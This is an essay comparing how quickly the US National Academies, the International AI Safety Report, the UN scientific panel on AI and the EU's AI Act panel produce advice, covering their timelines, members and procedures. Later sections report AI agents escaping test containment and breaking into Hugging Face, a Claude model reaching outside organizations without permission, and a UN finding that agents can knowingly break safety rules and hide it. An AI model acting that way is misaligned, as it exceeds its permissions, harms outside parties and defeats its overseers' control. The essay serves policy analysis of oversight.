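Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the government asked the Academies for a standing committee to answer its scientific questions. The committee first met on 11 March 2020, and its earliest rapid expert consultation is dated 14 March. A month after the first meeting it had written 11, according to the preface by its chair, Harvey Fineberg, to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* (2020). *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases Provides Rapid Response to Government* (Kearney, 2020) lists among them letters on severe illness in young Italian adults, social distancing and standards of care for overwhelmed hospitals.

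On 15 March four members answered questions from Kelvin Droegemeier, the head of the White House science office, about how long the virus survives on surfaces and how long it takes to make people ill. He had wanted "immediate feedback". The letter, in the National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultations on the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), probably took four days at most, since the committee had existed for only that long. It had one reviewer, Ellen Wright Clayton, a paediatrician and law professor. Twelve days later the committee sent an update on the same subject. The National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation Update on SARS-CoV-2 Surface Stability and Incubation* (2020) lists two arbiters and three reviewers, including Linsey Marr, an engineer who studies viruses in the air. Giving the White House a quick answer with thin review and then a better-checked one seems a sensible way to handle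 an urgent question.

The laboratory evidence on surfaces has held up fairly well. Early experiments found live virus on plastic and steel for up to three days. *SARS-CoV-2 Viability on 16 Common Indoor Surface Finish Materials* (Ronca, 2021) found that live virus dropped sharply on every material after four hours and remained on only one after 30 hours. In a letter of 7 April, the committee had warned that virus from infected people probably survives differently from virus grown in a laboratory, and that many laboratories did not control humidity (The Hospitalist, *Worrisome Persistence on Masks*).

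But surfaces turned out to matter little. In April 2021 the CDC put the risk of infection from touching a contaminated surface at generally less than 1 in 10,000 per contact. The letter had answered the White House's question, but that question was of minor importance.

Their answer about spread through the air was more useful. On 1 April 2020 Fineberg told the White House that the few available studies were consistent with people releasing the virus in fine particles as they breathe. The World Health Organization and the CDC were then emphasizing larger droplets, and neither treated fine particles as a main route until spring 2021, about 13 months later. In August 2020 the Academies held an online workshop on this disagreement, after volunteers and staff had spent about eight weeks organizing it.

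The National Academies' letter of 7 April 2020, *Rapid Expert Consultation on SARS-CoV-2 Survival in Relation to Temperature and Humidity*, also advised against assuming that warmer weather would reduce cases. US cases reached a new peak that July.

The Academies also used the short form for social science. With money from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Sloan Foundation, they set up a network of researchers to advise officials at every level of government. The network produced 12 rapid consultations, by the Academies' own count in Social Science Space's *NAS Outlines Successes of Societal Experts Action Network* (2021). It is harder to tell whether officials used them. American University's *SPA Professors Publish Evaluation Report on NASEM Pandemic Response Initiative* describes an outside evaluation by two of the university's professors, Elizabeth Suhay and Dave Marcotte.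 But the NSF also funded the evaluation, and the survey went to people who had attended the network's webinars, presumably its keener users.

### Four years on AI and work

Section 5105 of the *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* directly follows the section that created NAIAC. It required the NSF to hire the Academies within 90 days to study how AI affects American workers, with a report due within two years, by 1 January 2023.

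The committee started late, with its second meeting on 6 July 2022, 18 months after the law, going by the National Academies' list of events. At the third, in August, members were still dealing with committee formation and orientation, according to the agenda in the National Academies' *Committee on Automation and the U.S. Workforce* (2022). The main subject then was business automation. One member, the economist Laura Tyson, said at a meeting that companies' incentive was to use automation to cut labour costs, "period", according to TechTarget's *Study to discover effects of business automation on jobs*.

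The committee had held four of its ten meetings when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. The fifth, a week later, included briefings from AI experts. If ChatGPT came up there, the committee took notice of it one week after its release. In March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the members met in person to work out ideas for the final report.

The committee then largely rebuilt the study around language models. In the introduction, the members call it a "reconceptualization" of a 2017 report. Their first assumption about AI and work is that language models have brought the technology to a turning point. They admit that the 2017 committee underestimated how quickly language models would arrive and overestimated progress on self-driving cars.

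The delay helped in this case. If the committee had kept to the legal deadline, it would have finished a month after ChatGPT came out, and its report would probably have gone out of date within weeks. The extra time let the members change the report's subject. They did not have to ask for new terms, because Congress had asked about "artificial intelligence" without specifying which kind.

The last listed meeting was on 13 October 2023, but the Academies did not release the report until 21 November 2024, almost 23 months after the deadline and 47 months after the law. Counting from the December 2022 meeting, the advice lag was about 23 months. Review by nine people must account for part of the 13 months between the last listed meeting and the release. The official who had been running the study also stopped working on it at the end of 2023.

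The delay before publication is visible in the text. The members describe GPT-4 and Google's Gemini in the conclusion as released "just over the past year", which dates the passage to around the beginning of 2024. By publication, OpenAI had released o1, an early reasoning model. On METR's trend, the time horizon of the leading models grows about 8.5 times in 13 months, although that probably overstates the change in ordinary jobs.

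Much of the content could stand the delay because new models do not make its reasoning about jobs wrong. The members treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which AI may take over and others it may help with. They argue that higher productivity does not have to reduce employment. Their example is jet aircraft, which let each pilot carry passengers much further but made flying so popular that airlines hired more pilots.

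The committee's most urgent advice was for the country to track AI's progress and its effects on workers in close to real time (Blatt, 2024, *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*, the Academies' press release). An independent organization chartered by the government could do this by combining public and company data. The committee worked part-time and took almost four years, so it was well placed to see the need for such an organization.

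The law had also asked for recommendations, but the National Academies' task statement rules them out without giving a reason. Congress therefore waited for the slower study without getting recommendations, one of the main things that distinguish it from a rapid consultation. The committee did describe "opportunities" for the government, such as hiring more AI experts, but a congressional aide would find those harder to turn into a bill than NSCAI's draft clauses.

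### Ten weeks on AI and cyberattacks

The National Academies started their rapid consultation on AI and cybersecurity without a government request, because of growing interest in the subject. The money came from a family fund that supports the Academies' *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges*, an initiative that promises advice in "weeks to a few months". With private money, the Academies can skip the slow step of persuading an agency to pay, which may be the initiative's most useful feature.

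*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, published on 24 June 2026, was written by Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, Paul England, formerly of Microsoft Research, and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. The earliest access date in its reference list is 17 April, so the work took at least about ten weeks. The latest source is a newspaper article of 2 June, so the newest evidence was about three weeks old at publication, whereas the future-of-work committee's was most of a year old.

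They knew about that spring's leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Their summary makes these main points:

- Attackers will probably gain more than defenders in the near term. AI can compress an attacker's work, such as finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, into fewer steps. Defenders have to coordinate repairs across teams and systems, and that is harder to speed up.
- Cyber abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them, and there is no widely accepted way to do so.
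- Security has to improve across society, with better software and faster responses.
- Restricting access to the best models or exports of chips may buy time but won't last.
- In the long run, defenders could gain the advantage by using AI to check and repair their systems continuously.

The point about measurement has held up well, and METR reported the same difficulty in November. The point about restrictions looked stronger almost immediately, because the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in the same month as the consultation, too late to be cited.

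It is harder to check whether attackers have gained more than defenders, partly because of the missing measurements the authors complain about. They also don't estimate how long the "near term" will last. In Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, England called the short-term outlook "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic." An official deciding how quickly power companies must repair their software would want to know whether the near term means one year or five. Conclusions this general will probably stay true through several more generations of models, but they give the official less to act on.

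Despite the ban on policy advice, the paper suggests that new regulation may be justified in critical sectors and that the government should reexamine what companies must disclose about cyber risks. It ends by calling responsible action "the only viable path". These are in effect recommendations, though they name no agency to carry them out and set no date. No official had asked for the paper, so none has to respond to it, and there is no uptake lag to measure.

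### Small circles and lighter review

One objection to rapid consultations is that a few people who know each other write them and few others check them. The Academies publish the names of both groups, so readers can compare them.

| Product | Who asked | Authors | Reviewers | Arbiters | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on surfaces, 15 March 2020 | White House | 4 | 1 | None named | 4 days or less |
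| Update on surfaces, 27 March 2020 | Follow-up to the first letter | 1 | 3 | 2 | 12 days after the first letter |
| *AI and the Future of Work*, November 2024 | Congress | 10 | 9 | 2 | 47 months from the law |
| *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, June 2026 | The Academies | 3 | 5 | 1 | At least 10 weeks or so |

The cybersecurity paper involved a small circle of experts. Two of the five reviewers named by the National Academies, Steven Lipner and Hyrum Anderson, had co-written work that the paper cites. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the authors, had co-written at least two more of the cited papers. This is not improper and may be unavoidable in a specialized field, but such reviewers are unlikely to doubt the paper's basic account.

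The slower, full studies also draw on a small circle of people. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell co-chaired both the 2017 study of technology and work and its successor. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had also been an NSCAI commissioner, sat on both committees. The 2017 report missed the rise of language models even though it went through the full process.

More review would probably not have prevented that. Reviewers check that the evidence supports each claim and that the authors stay within their task, which is a good way to catch claims that go too far but does little to reveal developments the authors left out. More reviewers also would not have told the White House in March 2020 to ask about the coronavirus in air before asking about it on surfaces.

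The objection is stronger where people disagree about values or costs. Bliss and colleagues want security standards to rise everywhere, which someone would have to pay for. A balanced committee might have included someone from a small hospital or a town council, and any member could have published a dissent. The paper has three technical authors and includes no such perspective. For narrow factual questions, though, the short form has been about as accurate as the long one in these few cases, and much faster.

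### A committee that can choose its topics

The Academies are also setting up a standing committee on AI. Under the plan in the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts*, it will follow technical advances and pick its own topics, and it may then propose a workshop, a rapid consultation or a full consensus study. It would resemble the committee of March 2020, which could answer within days because its members were already in place.

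The 2020 committee also had officials waiting for its letters, but the AI committee will have to find its own readers. Under the Academies' principles, their work should have a sponsor or another decision maker who can act on it. The AI committee's page lists it as "in formation" and names no members or sponsor. Kearney (2026) did not mention the committee in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, a September overview of the Academies' work on AI.

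An obvious first topic would be cryptography, which Bliss and colleagues left out of their paper along with privacy and a few other subjects. They wrote that some of these might need a separate analysis.

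## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

The National Academies write mostly for one country, but a panel that advises the whole world has to persuade governments that distrust each other. The best-known way of doing that is slow. Representatives of the 195 governments in the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve the summary of each report line by line, which makes it hard for any of them to disown it later. On the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years, a report on AI begun in March 2026 would come out between 2031 and 2033.

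Two international bodies have tried to work much faster. The International AI Safety Report has published a full edition about once a year, with shorter updates in between. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must report every year and can publish a brief on a subject of its choice at any time. Neither asks governments to approve its text, which probably accounts for most of the time they save.

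### A report commissioned at a summit

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government, backed by 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a review of the science on the most advanced AI systems and gave it a one-year mandate. Yoshua Bengio, who had recently joined the advisory board of the UK's AI taskforce, chaired it. The interim version took six months, and the UK government (2024) published it in May 2024 for a second summit in Seoul.

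A team of writers, about 30 for the first full edition, drafts the text from existing research. Senior academics comment on it, and an Expert Advisory Panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN gives technical feedback. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, the text should acknowledge where experts disagree and why, but Bengio has the final say on the text. The Irish representative, who thought the tone of the interim version "excessively negative", could only publish a short dissent.

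Pouget and colleagues listed the drawbacks of the International AI Safety Report in 2024. Most of the countries involved were rich, and the UK had written the procedures alone. The report covered risks but not benefits, which many governments care about just as much. It also used only published sources, so it could not draw on AI companies' unpublished test results.

### Why a year was too long

| Release | Date | Months since the last | Main subject |
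|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | | Abilities and risks of advanced AI |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 8 | The same, at full length |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 9 | Reasoning models, agents and coding |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 1 | Safeguards and companies' risk management |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | 3 | Emerging risks from the most advanced systems |

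The updates were added to the original plan. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI was changing too fast for one publication a year, with significant changes sometimes arriving within weeks. The paper points to a change in how developers improve their models. Most gains had previously come from training larger models on more data, but in 2025 many of the biggest came from a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers, and from giving it more computing power while it works on a problem.

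The best models solved about 40% of a standard set of real software problems in late 2024 and over 60% by the autumn of 2025. The time horizon of the leading models grew from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year. In July 2025 several models reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Governments read about that in the update three months later, instead of waiting seven months for the next full edition.

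*Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) was less of a response to events. Its main finding, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report, was that the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled during 2025, with uncertain results. This finding could probably have waited for the full edition in February.

For a development at a random moment between May 2024 and February 2026, the two updates cut the average wait for the next release from 5.5 months to 3.7. But the updates came out a month apart, after a nine-month gap in which OpenAI released both o3 and GPT-5. Four evenly spaced releases would have cut the average wait to 2.6 months.

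Each release also contained evidence that was already weeks or months old. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), was finished on 5 December 2024, four to eight weeks before publication. In those weeks OpenAI announced test results for o3 that were much better than any earlier model's, and Bengio added a note about them. The October update's scores on a very hard exam for AI models were from August, so they were one to three months old.

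Measuring growth over a long period can put a report as far behind as a late deadline does. The seven-month doubling time in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition, reflects growth since 2019, whereas METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. A government planning a year ahead would expect 3.3-fold growth from the first figure and 6.9-fold growth from the second.

### Two proposals for the UN

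While Bengio's team was writing the first full edition, governments were negotiating over a UN panel. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that no single body could be fast, technically deep and acceptable to everyone, because these aims conflict. Governments are more likely to accept a text they helped to draft, but their involvement slows the drafting and may weaken the text.

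They therefore proposed two tracks: a broad UN report every few years, with governments involved throughout, and a yearly report by independent scientists covering only the risks of advanced AI. The candidates for a permanent host of the yearly report were the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. All three had weaknesses. The OECD, for instance, had the most experience with yearly technical reports, but China would be unlikely to join as an equal partner.

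Pouget and colleagues warned the UN against a purely scientific panel. They feared it would dilute the material on AI risks and still lack the political acceptance that comes from involving governments.

Eight months later, three scholars writing for the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, one of whom had also worked on the Carnegie paper, proposed that the UN try to do most of this in one body. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested three layers:

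- A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the annual report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states.
- A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report.
- Four working groups would each report every six months and could publish extra reports on urgent topics as drafts, without waiting for the council.

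The two-thirds rule was meant to prevent delays like those at the climate panel, where one government can hold up a sentence. Member states would still have had some control over the main report, while the urgent reports could have come out quickly.

### The panel the UN created

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governments agree to create a panel |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly sets its terms |
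| 25 September to 31 October 2025 | Open call for candidates |
| 12 February 2026 | Members' three-year terms begin |
| 3 March 2026 | First meeting |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Governments discuss it in Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief |
| 2027 | First comprehensive report |

Setting up the UN panel took about 17 months, one month longer than setting up NAIAC. Governments spent 11 of those months negotiating the terms, and finding members took the rest.

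The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the UN scientific panel on AI. The panel's forty members serve as individuals and summarize existing research in one report a year. The panel can also write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", without waiting for a request. It may describe policy options but not recommend any, and it may not cover military AI. It presents each report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others.

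Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that they wanted to give the panel some guidance and have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed procedures, so they left them out. This made the resolution vague, but it let the panel start without a plenary of member states, like the climate panel's, to settle its rules.

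The UN panel is only partly permanent, although co-chair Maria Ressa told member states, in a briefing transcribed by the UN, that they had created the first "standing" scientific body on AI. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review in 2027, and all 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. NAIAC's members also had terms that ended together, and the committee lost nearly all of them in one month.

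### Four months of work

The panel published its first report 120 days after its first meeting. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the members held more than 60 online meetings and met in person for three days in Madrid. Staff from the United Nations University helped them draft and edit, and officials from several UN agencies served as rapporteurs. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, which probably saved a good deal of negotiation.

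The UN had planned to present the panel's first annual report in July, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel instead called that report preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. This seems a sensible way to meet the deadline, since the panel had only four months to survey topics ranging from farming to child safety.

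Four months gave the members enough time to answer questions on which other researchers had already collected data. The report shows that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15%. It also shows that the best score on a hard mathematics test rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The newest dated source is from 28 May, 34 days before publication, so the evidence was about as recent as in any of Bengio's reports. For the time horizon, the members gave a doubling time of four to seven months, which includes both of METR's rates.

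The members said they could not draw confident conclusions on other questions, such as how AI affects jobs. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also could not settle how much AI helps people who want to make biological weapons, or whether the 40 or so kinds of AI governance measure work.

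More time would have helped only a little with gaps in the research, because the panel's terms limit it to existing studies and it has to wait for others to run the missing ones. A longer deadline would have been more useful for checking the text, consulting outside experts and covering sources in languages other than English, which a world panel should be good at finding.

### The first brief

Ten days after the preliminary report came out, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

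The panel published a brief about it on 21 September, 72 days after the attack began and two months after OpenAI's confirmation. Without the power to issue briefs, the members would have had to wait at least another three months for the 2027 report. The July report had listed subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control over AI agents. The panel therefore had to change its plans, and it did so unusually quickly for a body that had existed for half a year.

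The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the brief. Researchers had warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that all three were present in the attack. It treated careless cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. It separated the facts of the incident from what more capable agents might do later, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

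Seventy-two days is still slow compared with the National Academies, whose letter on surfaces took at most four days in March 2020. The panel may have finished earlier and held the brief for the week when world leaders meet in New York. It published an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Accepting less editing and scrutiny for the sake of speed is reasonable for an incident this recent, provided that the members later correct any errors.

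The brief's effect is unclear. 80,000 Hours lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill to ban superintelligence among the responses to the incident, but nothing connects these to the panel. No government is required to respond to the panel, whereas the EU's scientific panel also supports a body with enforcement powers.

### How the proposals fared

Events have supported half of the Carnegie proposal. The yearly report by independent scientists continued past its one-year mandate, and the scientists found that even a year between reports was too long. But the report still had no permanent international home in October 2025, when its secretariat consisted of staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

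Pouget and colleagues wrongly expected a UN process to be too slow for advanced AI. The General Assembly chose the purely scientific design they had advised against, and the panel produced a report in four months. Their fear of dilution was partly justified, because the July report covers seven domains and the control of advanced AI takes up only part of one or two. The September brief made up for much of that.

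They also predicted that such a panel would struggle for political acceptance, and the United States did object. The Inquirer quoted an American representative, Lovelace, as saying the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The United States would probably still have objected to a slower panel with more government involvement, because those regimes would have been among the governments approving its text. Approval at the climate panel has become harder as climate change has become more political, according to Oweke.

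The climate model may suit AI better for the political half of the job, which the UN has in effect given to the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue's co-chairs are to look for common understandings among governments before the 2027 review, while the scientists publish without waiting for them. This is a version of the two tracks, with the slower political track reduced to a meeting of up to two days a year and some consultations.

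The Oxford proposal came closer to what happened. Morse and colleagues had wanted extra reports on urgent topics, published first as drafts, and the September brief was almost exactly that. The General Assembly dropped their proposed council of member states, so the two-thirds rule was never tested. Dropping their proposed ban on members with current industry ties has caused the panel more trouble.

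### Who chose the members, and who pays them

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the UN's telecommunications agency, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the applicants. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them. Lovelace also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

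This complaint has some merit. The UN published its criteria, but they included balance between regions, sexes and levels of development as well as expertise. With 65 applicants for every place, this left Guterres a lot of discretion. The digital office that reviewed the candidates also coordinates the panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to give that office the job and preferred a wider group of UN agencies, some of which do take part.

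No bloc appears to control the panel. It has two American members, two Chinese and one Russian, and no country may have more than two. UN staff cannot change its findings.

Critics have also described the report's text as political. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report defines AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them. Salvaggio argues that this definition, though meant to be neutral, could lead governments to overlook who is responsible. Salvaggio acknowledges that a later chapter attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but that point appears in a bullet on page 38, and officials are more likely to copy the definition.

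The most serious dispute is about money. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at big American technology companies. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN's general defence, in its FAQ, is that members serve as individuals and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The resolution requires these disclosures at nomination and afterwards, but it does not require the UN to publish them or a member with a conflict to stay out of a particular discussion. Donations to the panel must be made public, so anyone can learn that Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for its work, but the members' own interests may remain unpublished.

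None of this shows that the findings are wrong. The brief is unfavorable to OpenAI, and there may be few people who understand the most advanced models and have no connection to AI companies or their funders. Publishing the disclosures would answer much of the criticism without slowing the panel down. Members of the US vaccine committee declared their interests publicly at the December 2020 emergency meeting and still voted the next day.

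### One chair for both

The UN says its panel fills a gap left by existing bodies. That is doubtful for advanced AI, because Bengio's team had already published an interim report and a full edition when the General Assembly set the panel's terms. The team later narrowed its 2026 edition to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN's work.

The two bodies share people as well as subjects. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. At least four more of the panel's 40 members, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, have contributed to the International AI Safety Report. The UN's July report cites it repeatedly, including for the argument that governments must either act on thin evidence or risk acting too late.

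Pouget and colleagues had recommended sharing some experts, so that the UN could draw on the technical depth of the yearly report. This probably helped the panel write so quickly, because several members already knew the literature. It also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence, because some of the same people worked on both. A minister who reads the same warning in both might mistake it for an independent second opinion.

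Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, describes a further difficulty with Bengio's position. In April 2025 the UK government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, citing Bengio's "unique relationship" with the report as its chair. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project Bengio leads. Kahl accepts that governments should seek out the most distinguished scientists and that each role may be properly managed, but objects that nobody has shown who checks how the roles fit together. Reusing a trusted expert saves months of recruitment, so governments in a hurry will be tempted to keep doing it.

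## The EU's scientific panel for general-purpose AI

Yoshua Bengio also sits on a third body, the European Union's scientific panel of independent experts on AI. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel advise governments in general, but the EU's panel advises a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The Office enforces the EU's AI Act for *general-purpose AI models*, the legal term for models that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from AI companies, test their models and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales.

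Article 68 of the Act, which came into force in August 2024, provides for the panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), dated 7 March 2025, sets the panel's working rules. These rules let the panel, unlike the other committees, send the Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk. The Office then has two weeks to decide what to do.

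### Sixty members from 37 countries

The European Commission has appointed 60 members to the panel, the most allowed. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU's 27 countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of those countries should have between one and three members, if enough qualified people apply. According to the nationalities on the Commission's list, 49 members come from the area, one more than the minimum, and 11 from elsewhere. Liechtenstein is the only country in the area without a member.

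Members may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests publicly, which the UN does not require of its panel. Most work in universities. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at Cambridge, and according to the university, four other members work or used to work at the same AI research centre. These five people form another fairly small circle, though they can't decide much alone on a panel of 60.

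The Commission keeps a *reserve list* of qualified applicants whom it did not appoint. If a member resigns, the Commission can choose a replacement from the list without another call for applications. The list is less useful when a new subject comes up, because all 60 seats are filled and an expert can join only when a member leaves. SAGE and the FDA's vaccine committee could add an expert for one question.

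However, a panel this large needs fewer additions. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought people in eight fields, from cyberattacks to measuring computing power. It mentioned "loss of control and containment failures" a year before AI agents at two companies escaped their tests.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, jointly provide the secretariat. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may then appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Three of the panel's 60 members can therefore start on a question while the others work on something else.

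The Commission's power to dismiss members is narrower than the US health secretary's. Under the regulation, it may dismiss a member who resigns or who no longer meets the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call adds a vaguer ground, allowing dismissal of a member who can no longer contribute effectively. None of these grounds would easily justify removing every member at once, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did with ACIP, but the Commission decides whose terms to renew.

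### The fast routes and where they can stall

| Route | Who must agree | Time limit for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the members' own initiative | The members who want to do it | None |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the panel (31 of 60) | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Request for a company's information | A rapporteur and a third of the panel (20 of 60) | Two weeks from a complete request |

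Members may decide at any time to prepare an alert or begin another task on their own initiative. No official has to approve the agenda first, whereas a federal officer must approve NAIAC's. But the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work that members start themselves is unpaid. Members also can't ask for a company's documents without an appointed rapporteur, so officials who disliked a topic could slow work on it considerably by not appointing one.

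The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations meets those conditions. The alert need only give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

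An alert needs a majority of all the members, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. The panel's rules of procedure could ease this requirement with a *silence procedure*, in which a text passes unless members object by a certain date. But the secretariat has to agree to those rules, and the office that would receive the alert makes up half of the secretariat.

Once the Office has a complete alert, it must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can ask the panel for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert then stops being complete until the panel answers. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask, and it sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Under Article 90, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers after a complete alert but is not required to. If the Office refuses to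 request documents, it must give the panel its reasons, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

The Office also has to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes any measure. The Board has met about every three months, according to the dates on the European Commission's page about it. Since the Office only has to inform the Board, it could presumably do so by email instead of waiting up to about three months for the next meeting.

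A rapporteur who wants a company's documents needs the support of 20 panel members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request asks for no more than necessary. The AI Office weighs the need for the documents against the protection of the company's trade secrets. If it agrees to the request, it may prepare a formal one for the Commission to send. The Office has two weeks to decide, not counting the time the company takes to reply. It can still refuse access afterwards if it sees a risk to data security.

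Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read what the company sends, and only for a limited time. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 members would be voting on evidence they had not seen. They would have to rely on a summary by the three who had, who might have to leave out the most sensitive parts. This seems the most awkward feature of the design, because the most serious alerts would probably depend on confidential evidence.

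If members need a week to draft an alert from public evidence and a week to vote, and the alert spends two weeks at the Office, the process takes four weeks. METR's time horizon would grow by about 16% in that time if it doubled every 131 days. If members need company documents first, the Office's decision adds two weeks and the company's reply perhaps four, for a total of ten weeks and growth of about 45%. Any request for more information would add more time.

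### Twenty-two months to appoint the panel

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the panel's rules | 1 August 2024 to 7 March 2025 | 218 |
| Preparing the call for experts | 7 March to 16 June 2025 | 101 |
| Open call | 16 June to 14 September 2025 | 90 |
| Choosing the members | 14 September 2025 to 1 June 2026 | 260 |

The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) gives the dates of the call, and its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) gives the date of the appointment. The four steps took 669 days, or 22 months. The panel met no later than 9 October 2026, so its set-up lag was between 22 and 26 months, compared with 16 months for NAIAC and 17 for the UN panel.

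Legal groundwork took the first seven months. The Act left the panel's rules to a separate regulation, and the Commission had to consult the AI Board, which did not meet until 10 September 2024, about the number of experts. It is less clear why the call for experts then took more than three months, since much of its text repeats the regulation.

The longest step was choosing the members, which took two and a half times as long as the UN took to pick its panel. The quotas probably explain part of the difference. If all 30 countries in the area have a qualified applicant, a national of each gets one of the 60 seats. Up to 12 more seats can go to people from outside the area, which leaves at least 18. The Commission also had to cover eight fields, aim for a balance of men and women, and check declarations that went back five years and covered close relatives. One late withdrawal could upset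 several of these balances.

The enforcement date may have reduced the urgency of appointing the panel. The Commission appointed the members 62 days before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so in one sense it was on time. But it had planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). For ten of the twelve months between those dates, the panel had no members. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out in that time, and on METR's trend the time horizon grew about fivefold.

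### After the summer's incidents

The new members faced a serious case within weeks of their appointment, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organizations without permission.

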